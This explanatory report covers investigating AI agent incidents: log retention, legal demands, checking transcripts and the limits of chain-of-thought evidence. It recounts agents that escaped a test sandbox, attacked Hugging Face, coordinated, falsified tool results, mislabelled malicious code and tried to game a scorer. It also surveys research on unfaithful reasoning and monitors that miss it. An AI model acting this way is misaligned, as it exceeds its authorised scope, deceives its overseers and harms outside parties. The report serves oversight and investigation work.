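METR's access to the Hugging Face case was much narrower. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Their scope excluded earlier incidents from training and OpenAI's own investigation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms for access", and wanted a neutral third party to have access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates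 transport accidents.

When access is voluntary, the company may also control publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. They expect later reviews to have different terms. Anthropic has since given METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

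### Why the deployer may not have the chain of thought

A deployer can save everything the model writes if it runs the model on its own machines, but a deployer that rents a model receives only what the developer sends back.

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, since rivals could train their own models on the raw text. During 2025, Anthropic and Google also moved to summaries for their leading models. All three companies could return the underlying reasoning to the deployer's program in encrypted form. The program sends it back at the next step so that the model can continue its work.

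The hospital's transcript may contain a readable summary and an encrypted block of text that the hospital cannot read. The hospital should keep both, because the developer may be able to decrypt the block, and investigators could then check the summary against it.

Developers also delete their copies. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer normally stores nothing. A hospital might well want such an agreement, because its prompts contain patients' records. Even with 30-day retention, if an audit took place after eight months, the developer would already have deleted about seven months of its records. Companies revise these terms,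 so an investigator needs the contract and policy that applied on the day of the run.

Developers can share a model's raw chains of thought when they choose to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A developer that refuses an investigator the same access cannot easily blame a technical obstacle, unless it has already deleted the text.

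### What EU law requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the system's provider, roughly the company that develops it, to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

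Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control, which is a serious limitation for AI agents. A bank that assesses borrowers with a rented model would have to keep the logs on its own systems, but not the raw chain of thought on the developer's servers, which it does not control. Article 12 requires a record of events and does not mention reasoning, so a company could probably comply without storing any chain of thought.

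These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in regulated products.

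The amendments did not change the wording of the logging articles, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some products if sectoral law protects people at least as well. The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. A company building a loan-assessment agent could use that agreement to secure fuller logs.

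The hospital's billing agent, the PocketOS coding agent and a vending machine agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents, which gives them some reason to keep records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to analyse an incident's root cause or what information to use.

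### Litigation holds and compulsory demands

In American civil cases, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, even those it would normally delete. Its lawyers usually issue a litigation hold, a notice telling employees not to delete them. That works for email, but even if every employee complies, an AI agent can overwrite its memory file, and the developer's servers will keep deleting old runs. The hospital therefore has to copy the memory files, turn off automatic deletion on its own systems, and ask the developer and the tool provider to preserve particular runs. Companies outside a dispute generally have no duty to preserve records for it until they receive a subpoena, so the hospital's lawyers should not rely on a request alone for long.

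Regulators can demand records before any lawsuit begins. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does this through civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas. These demands can require documents, information and testimony, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

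On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, which reported that the investigation began that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). State authorities have comparable powers, and in June several states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe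 into possible user harm*).

The FTC's list suits the law it enforces. The agency can show that a company misled customers by comparing the company's marketing with what its incident records show it knew, without proving that an AI agent intended anything. Curi doesn't mention a specific demand for transcripts or chains of thought, though documents about security incidents could well include them. Testimony can establish who read those documents and what they decided to do.

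The FTC can compel the production of records that METR has to request. But Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse an AI incident in depth. A regulator could hire outside evaluators, and should do so before drafting the demand, because a request for "all logs" may not produce the model version or the settings needed to run the agent again.

### How long to keep the records

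Ezell and colleagues list storage costs and privacy as reasons companies delete logs early. Cost is the weaker reason, at least for text. A run of 100,000 tokens takes about 400 kilobytes, so a million runs would fill about 400 gigabytes, which costs roughly $10 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Screenshots, or a log that saves the whole input again at every step, could make the files a hundred times larger. Even then, storage would usually cost far less than running the agent a million times.

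Privacy is a much better reason to limit what is kept. The hospital's transcripts contain diagnoses, and a thief could take years of them at once. European data protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Preservation orders can be broad. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included conversations that users had deleted themselves, and most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

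Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. They also suggest allowing longer storage from the start for riskier work, such as helping users make financial decisions. This is sensible, but a 30-day default is too short for harms that people discover through audits.

A company could keep different records for different periods. The hospital could store model versions, settings and prompt edits for years, since these reveal almost nothing about patients. It could keep full transcripts for perhaps a year, in encrypted storage that few people can open, and then keep only a random sample. If the agent had inflated the codes in 5 per cent of runs, a sample of 200 would contain about ten examples. The hospital would also need a contract requiring the developer to keep the raw chain of thought if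 it wanted that for the sampled runs.

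## Checking that the records are true and complete

Even if the hospital had kept its billing agent's transcripts, an investigator would still need to check that they were accurate and complete. Part of a run's record can be lost when a computer restarts, and an agent with enough access can falsify its own record. Investigators faced both problems after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and have described in unusual detail how they dealt with them.

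### The break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Many of the exercises may have been impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises.

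On 8 July, agents stuck on such exercises began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for downloading software. They reached the internet through the same server. There they found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and they then exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

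Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company had found the connection from its own logs alone, but they found it on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had discovered Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had been using, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

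### Tracing messages to their authors

The researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had a copy of the agents' message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files, and eventually received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

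Each agent signed its messages with a name it had made up, and nothing stopped another agent from using the same name. At least one agent posted under another's name by accident. The researchers therefore searched the transcripts for the tool call that had posted a given message. A match tied the message to a single run, so they could see what the agent had read and what it had written to itself before posting. By the last visit they could trace almost any message, and they concluded the names were mostly reliable.

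On 13 July some agents adopted digital signatures to prevent impersonation. METR counted 429 signed messages and 19 agents that published a key. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the message, but nothing had established which agent held the key. One agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature. An investigator who finds "signed approval received" in a log should therefore check both the signature and whether anyone verified it at the time.

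### Measuring what was missing

Tracing also showed how incomplete the first set of transcripts was. By the second visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the researchers could find the author of only three. OpenAI later found six, and from a larger sample it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The 285 transcripts gave a detailed and apparently coherent account even though most of the participants were missing from it.

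For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts under a simpler rule, which was to include every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the board's address. The researchers then repeated the test with 100 new messages. They found the exact tool call for 93 of them. For another six they found only the probable author, often because the transcript broke off early or had lost a section, and they could not trace the last one. METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95 per cent of the messages, and that the transcripts capture a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

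A sample of 100 leaves a fair margin of error. With one untraced author in 100, the true share of untraced authors could be as high as 5.4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, so "well over 95 per cent" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. With seven missing tool calls, the true share of missing calls could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent. This is at least consistent with a separate estimate that the agents' restarts had erased 3 to 4 per cent of activity.

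The sample came from the board, so it could not include agents that communicated only by other means, and some communication did happen elsewhere. The board itself may also have been incomplete, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but it had no transcripts from the 19th. Random sampling also does little to guard against deliberate deletion, because someone hiding an agent's conduct needs to remove only a few messages, and a sample of 100 would probably contain none of them.

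### Rebuilding the times

An investigator may need to know whether an agent read a warning before or after it acted. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers it could not reconstruct those timestamps in the time available.

The researchers looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example because it checked the computer's clock or received a dated reply from a website. They assumed that every step between two such moments took equally long. If an agent saw that it was 10:00, took 40 steps and then saw that it was 10:20, they would put the tenth step at 10:05.

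METR tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. METR acknowledges that the test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because it covers only stretches of a transcript where known times are close together. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The estimates are accurate enough to show that an agent had hours in which to stop, but not to show which of two agents acted first.

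The two reports can also be checked against each other. METR puts the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on 10 July, and the first command on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 the next day. OpenAI gives 9:41 and 16:07. This agreement is reassuring, but the reports are not fully independent, because METR took some technical details from the companies' timelines and OpenAI drew on METR's work. They disagree about what the agent found at 9:41, with METR mentioning two working credentials and OpenAI 14. Both may be right in some sense, but a defence lawyer would certainly ask about the difference, and someone would have to check the raw records to explain it.

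### What the agents wrote about the attack

Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did on its servers. The agents' chains of thought also showed that agents had recognised the limits of their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

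METR found no agent that stated that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. This undermines the most innocent explanation, that the agents misunderstood their instructions. But METR looked for such statements in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so nobody knows how many of the 700 attackers made them. A written statement also may not reflect what produced the conduct.

A few agents did hold back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could use an account it had found on a compromised system to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent that had discovered the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

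The agents' actions are also evidence of purpose, but that evidence is mixed. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the intruder ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, which suggests some care to avoid damage. METR describes an agent that submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. A false label is evidence of deception even if the agent never wrote that it meant to deceive anyone.

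None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. It may help to show negligence, because the company had text in which its agents acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI expanded that system after the incident and tuned its methods with hindsight, so its claim does not establish what a careful company would have caught in July.

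### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI published its first explanation of the models' motive the day after it connected the two incidents. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

METR and Redwood came to a different conclusion. Within hours of finding one another, the agents could produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. According to the researchers' statement in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked "so they could trick it". In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such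 check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

METR supports this partly with an AI model's classification of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30 per cent. These figures are weak evidence, because the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate.

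The agents' situation is more persuasive, because an agent that already has the correct flag gains nothing by stealing it. But it could still use a worked solution that relied on the specified flaw, so OpenAI's first account was probably incomplete rather than wrong. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that most agents already had the flag and carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. Its technical report, published the same day, still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions.

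Someone who had only Hugging Face's logs would have seen agents downloading private test data and could reasonably have concluded that they did so to get the answers. An investigator needed the chains of thought and the paper that the agents had read to reach METR's explanation. Which explanation is right would hardly matter to a charge of unauthorised access, because the agents gained access either way. It could matter more to negligence, because a developer that knows its models try to game their scorers has more reason to expect this kind of incident.

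### Falsified tool records

The imagined scorer also gave agents a reason to tamper with their transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the collection, in which an agent had made a tool return a false result. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to recognise. METR might have missed larger or subtler falsifications, but it argues that agents capable of those would probably have left some intermediate attempts, and it saw none. That inference is sensible, but it depends on how well METR searched.

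The researchers learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit, after they had submitted two versions of their report to OpenAI. An earlier search for deception had missed them. The later search also missed a falsified result in the transcript of the agent that had founded the message board.

The chains of thought helped expose the false results. METR found no evidence that agents had manipulated their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and in the examples it published, agents openly described what they were testing. An investigator can therefore look for places where a tool's recorded result does not fit the surrounding text. This will not always work. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the chain of thought itself misled investigators.

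OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. When a company vouches for its logs, the investigator should ask which logs it means and who has compared them with the transcripts the company handed over.

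Agents also edited log files inside their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those elsewhere, which is good evidence for keeping logs where agents cannot change them. But if an agent interferes with the tool that reports a result, even a protected log can contain a false result. To detect that, an investigator needs a record from the system the agent was acting on, such as the log of the server that was supposed to receive the command.

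### Using AI to review the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need about 100 hours of nonstop reading per transcript and some 65 working years for all 1,300. The researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

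The AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised the malicious code labelled as diagnostics without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the researchers asked a second reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

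GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. In court, the other side would compare this to asking a suspect to summarise the evidence. That would be a fair objection, although carelessness is a more likely problem than dishonesty.

Hugging Face faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running AI agents over the log of the intruder's actions to reconstruct the attack. The company ran open-source models itself, so it did not depend on the models it was investigating. An investigator at a developer's offices could do the same. An open model can run on the developer's own machines, so using it need not expose trade secrets to a competitor.

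A different model will make mistakes too, and somebody has to measure them. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 10,000 of the hospital's billing runs and flags 400 as inflated. A person should read some of the flagged runs to see how many are false alarms, and a random sample of the other 9,600 to see how many inflated bills the AI missed. If she reads 200 of those and finds four inflated bills, the AI has probably missed about 190. She should read the runs before she sees the AI's summaries, which could sway her judgement.

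### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, all about the agents or the test and none about what OpenAI's staff had known. According to OpenAI's own report, staff investigated an alert on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the break-in began, and traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the internal server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The outside researchers did not examine that decision, although it matters more to a recklessness or negligence claim than almost anything the agents wrote.

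OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase others. A court would need the original wording, because a paraphrase can make an ambiguous fragment sound like a confession. The researchers say that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. Forlini notes that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it had given the agents.

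The researchers also could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access to it. This is an understandable security measure, and it need not destroy evidence as long as the company keeps the weights and the means to decrypt them. But although the researchers could read what the model had done, they could not test what it would have done under other conditions.

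### Checking an ordinary case

The hospital's transcripts would be much shorter, and the health programme has its own copy of every claim. An investigator could draw 300 claims at random and look for the tool call that submitted each one. If all 300 have a matching tool call, at 95 per cent confidence no more than about 1 per cent of all claims lack one. A claim without a tool call may mean that a transcript is missing, or that a person filed the claim by hand. She should also take tool calls from the transcripts and look for the matching claims, since a missing claim may mean that the submission failed or that the record is false. Because deliberate deletions are likely to be few and well chosen, she should trace every claim that a patient or an auditor has disputed.

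To show that nobody altered the records later, the hospital could seal them with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string. The software hashes the first log entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, and continues in this way:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n),

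where H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash stored with entry n. Changing entry 500 would change its hash and all the hashes after it. At regular intervals, the hospital would have to send the latest hash to someone outside, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. Otherwise, anyone who controlled the log could alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the billing agent had falsified a tool's result, the chain would preserve the false result. If the hospital had run a second agent without logging it, the chain would still be intact, and the investigator would find out only from claims in the health programme's files that matched no transcript.

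## How far a chain of thought can be believed

A chain of thought reads like a confession. The model writes it at the time of the act, usually in the first person, and often states both an aim and some doubt about it. Agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote, more plainly than most human defendants do, that the attack was outside their task and that they would carry on anyway.

People take human confessions seriously partly because a person has some access to his own motives, and partly because he rarely admits to a crime he didn't commit. Neither reason applies to a language model. It produces its chain of thought one token at a time, like any other text, and it learned from a lot of writing in which people explain themselves. Its chain of thought would probably sound like someone giving his reasons whether or not those were the model's real reasons.

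### Three claims about one sentence

Suppose the hospital's billing agent writes, "The note describes a long consultation, so the higher code applies", and then files the higher code. An investigator who quotes that sentence may be claiming only that the model wrote it before filing the bill, which she can check in the records. She may be claiming that the sentence influenced the filing, so that the agent would probably have filed a lower code if the sentence had read "short consultation". Or she may be claiming that the agent chose the higher code for the reason it gave, the long consultation, and not because it was instructed to maximise receipts.

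A sentence in a chain of thought can influence an act without giving the act's true cause. The instruction to maximise receipts might make the agent more likely to call 20 minutes "long", and the word "long" might then lead it to choose the higher code. The sentence would omit the instruction's influence, which is what a prosecutor most needs to know.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports what produced the output. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for this. The model's internal calculations must contain the content of the written step, and that content must help cause the output. Checking this directly requires looking inside the model, so most tests check it indirectly by changing the text the model is given.

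### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up a model's reasons for an answer, so researchers add a hint to the question and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues used hints such as a suggested answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

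*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts both studies and extends the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted the hint as an influence if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. For each of those runs, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chain of thought and judged whether it relied on the hint or merely mentioned it.

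The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the runs it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. It also varied a good deal with the type of hint. The models acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access 79 per cent of the time, a Stanford professor's opinion 54 per cent of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation 36 per cent of the time.

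That pattern is moderately encouraging for an investigator looking for a broken rule, but less so in the hospital case, where the suspected cause is an ordinary business instruction that the agent had no obvious reason to mention. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

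The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young tried a second method, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain phrases and sent only the rest to AI judges. The overall rate rose to 82.6 per cent. For the professor's opinion it rose from 54 to 97 per cent, because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present him as the reason for the answer. Similarly, a company memo can mention a competitor's price without stating that the company set its own price to match.

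The rate can differ greatly between studies of the same model. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double what Chen and colleagues had found, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the changed answers in Young's study may also have been due to chance, since a model that was unsure of its first answer might have changed it without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint and makes them open-ended, so that the model is unlikely to guess the suggested wrong answer.

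Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user would see. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. An agent's closing message to a customer or manager is usually a much poorer record than its chain of thought.

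### Cutting and altering the reasoning

The hint test checks whether the chain of thought states the true cause of the model's answer. Researchers test whether the chain of thought affected the answer at all by changing it after the model has finished writing it, then making the model answer from the changed version.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning off halfway. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the rest. They can also insert a mistake, such as a wrong sum, and see whether it carries through to the answer. If the model does worse when they paraphrase its reasoning, it may have been using the original wording to store information that a human reader could not see.

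Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on Claude models in 2023. According to Young, they found that how much the answer depended on the text varied substantially from task to task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) adds that reasoning seemed to become less faithful as models grew larger and more capable. Later research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a model may keep writing what looks like deliberation long after it has settled on its answer.

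Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. This is good evidence that, in mathematics at least, the model was not hiding useful content in its choice of words. But Anthropic also believes that the model does slightly better when its reasoning is replaced with filler such as "1 2 3" than when it is removed entirely. The model can therefore do some calculation while producing unrelated text.

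An investigator could use this test on a single transcript, for example by changing "long consultation" to "short consultation" in the billing agent's reasoning and checking whether it then chooses a lower code. A change in the code would show that the sentence mattered, but not why the agent had called the consultation long. If the code stayed the same, the agent might have ignored the sentence, or it might have reread the treatment note and corrected the edit.

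### Readers can misjudge an accurate text

For many purposes, an investigator only needs to detect a particular kind of conduct, not fully explain its causes. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given reader can detect it from the chain of thought more accurately than a simple baseline would.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that reading a chain of thought can fail. The chain of thought may omit the relevant information, it may include it in a form that is hard to follow, or it may be clear and the reader may still draw the wrong conclusion.

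Li and colleagues documented the last of these. They had open-weight models look for security flaws in computer code, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the reference answer. On one model's analyses, they matched the human labels 42 per cent of the time; answering "correct" every time would have matched 53 per cent. Across analyses by three models, they recognised only four of 34 incorrect ones. In one case, all three jurors accepted an explanation of a memory error. The error could not happen, because the functions involved all stop at the same point in the text.

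Two human experts given the same material agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but not hopeless. This is another reason for people to check AI reviewers' work.

A reader's success can also be misleading, because the chain of thought may have contributed nothing to it. In a second experiment by Li and colleagues, an AI monitor correctly identified whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer.

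### When the agent has to write it down

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the hint studies as evidence about misconduct. Adopting a suggested answer takes no reasoning, so a model can choose the answer internally and then write a justification for it. A model is less able to do this on a harder task, because it produces each token in one pass through its network, which allows only a fixed number of steps. If the task needs more sequential steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

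Emmons and colleagues argued that the chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it for the task. In an article METR published in August 2025, Sydney Von Arx likewise found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model depends on it, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes. Tomek Korbak and colleagues drew a similar distinction that year. Experiments support these claims up to a point. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that monitors reading the chain of thought reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks.

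Anthropic accepts a limited version of the argument. It has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. But it expects that if a topic does not appear legibly in the chain of thought, the model is not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may need written reasoning for one part of a task while something it doesn't write down also influences the answer. In the paper's example, a model diagnosing a patient has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, which it does in its chain of thought. It can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass without ever mentioning it.

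They measured how often this happens by comparing runs with and without a given detail in the prompt. If p₁ is the share of runs that reach a particular answer with the detail and p₀ the share without it, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the answers in the first group owe something to the detail. If a model reaches the diagnosis in 50 per cent of runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't, R is 20 per cent. A chain of thought that reported this influence properly would mention it in at least a fifth of those answers.

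On a difficult diagnosis task, Bürger and colleagues considered only correct answers that the model could almost never reach without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of them, and another clinical detail at least 24 per cent. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The experiments used open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on harmless tasks, so the figures may not apply to the agents in the 2026 incidents. But the experiments do show that the reasoning a model needs to reach an answer can still omit factors that influenced it.

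Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, which they have not yet tested. They expect the text to be informative when the conduct requires many consecutive steps of reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face fits that condition quite well. The agents had to find credentials, exploit unknown flaws and coordinate with one another over days, and it's hard to see how they could have done this without writing about it. If their transcripts had shown no trace of an attack, an investigator should have suspected that they were the wrong transcripts.

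The rule is much less reassuring in the hospital case. Choosing the higher of two billing codes or leaving a refund unpaid takes only a single judgement, and an agent could do either thousands of times without needing to write anything about revenue. Even in a long operation, an agent may need to write down its plan but not its motive. It must work out how to get from one server to the next, but whatever led it to do so may have acted in one pass.

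Models can also do a growing range of things without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large increase in the tasks Astra can complete with its reasoning switched off. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold. An investigator who relies on the argument from difficulty therefore has to make it for the particular model, because a plan that GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to write out might leave no trace in Astra's transcript.

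### What degrades the record

Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. During reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the software also scores the reasoning and penalises anything that looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks better while behaving much as before.

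Developers try to keep the reasoning away from the scoring for this reason, but they don't always succeed. Anthropic found that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the scoring in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all in office tasks, graphical software use or a small set of scientific and technical exercises. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6, which never paid the Snickers refund. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed what its models write. Mythos Preview also learned from the transcripts of earlier models, some of which descended from models that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

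Training pressure can also affect a model's reasoning indirectly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that rewarding the wrong thing can itself make a model harder to monitor. It also cites evidence that training on the answers can change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

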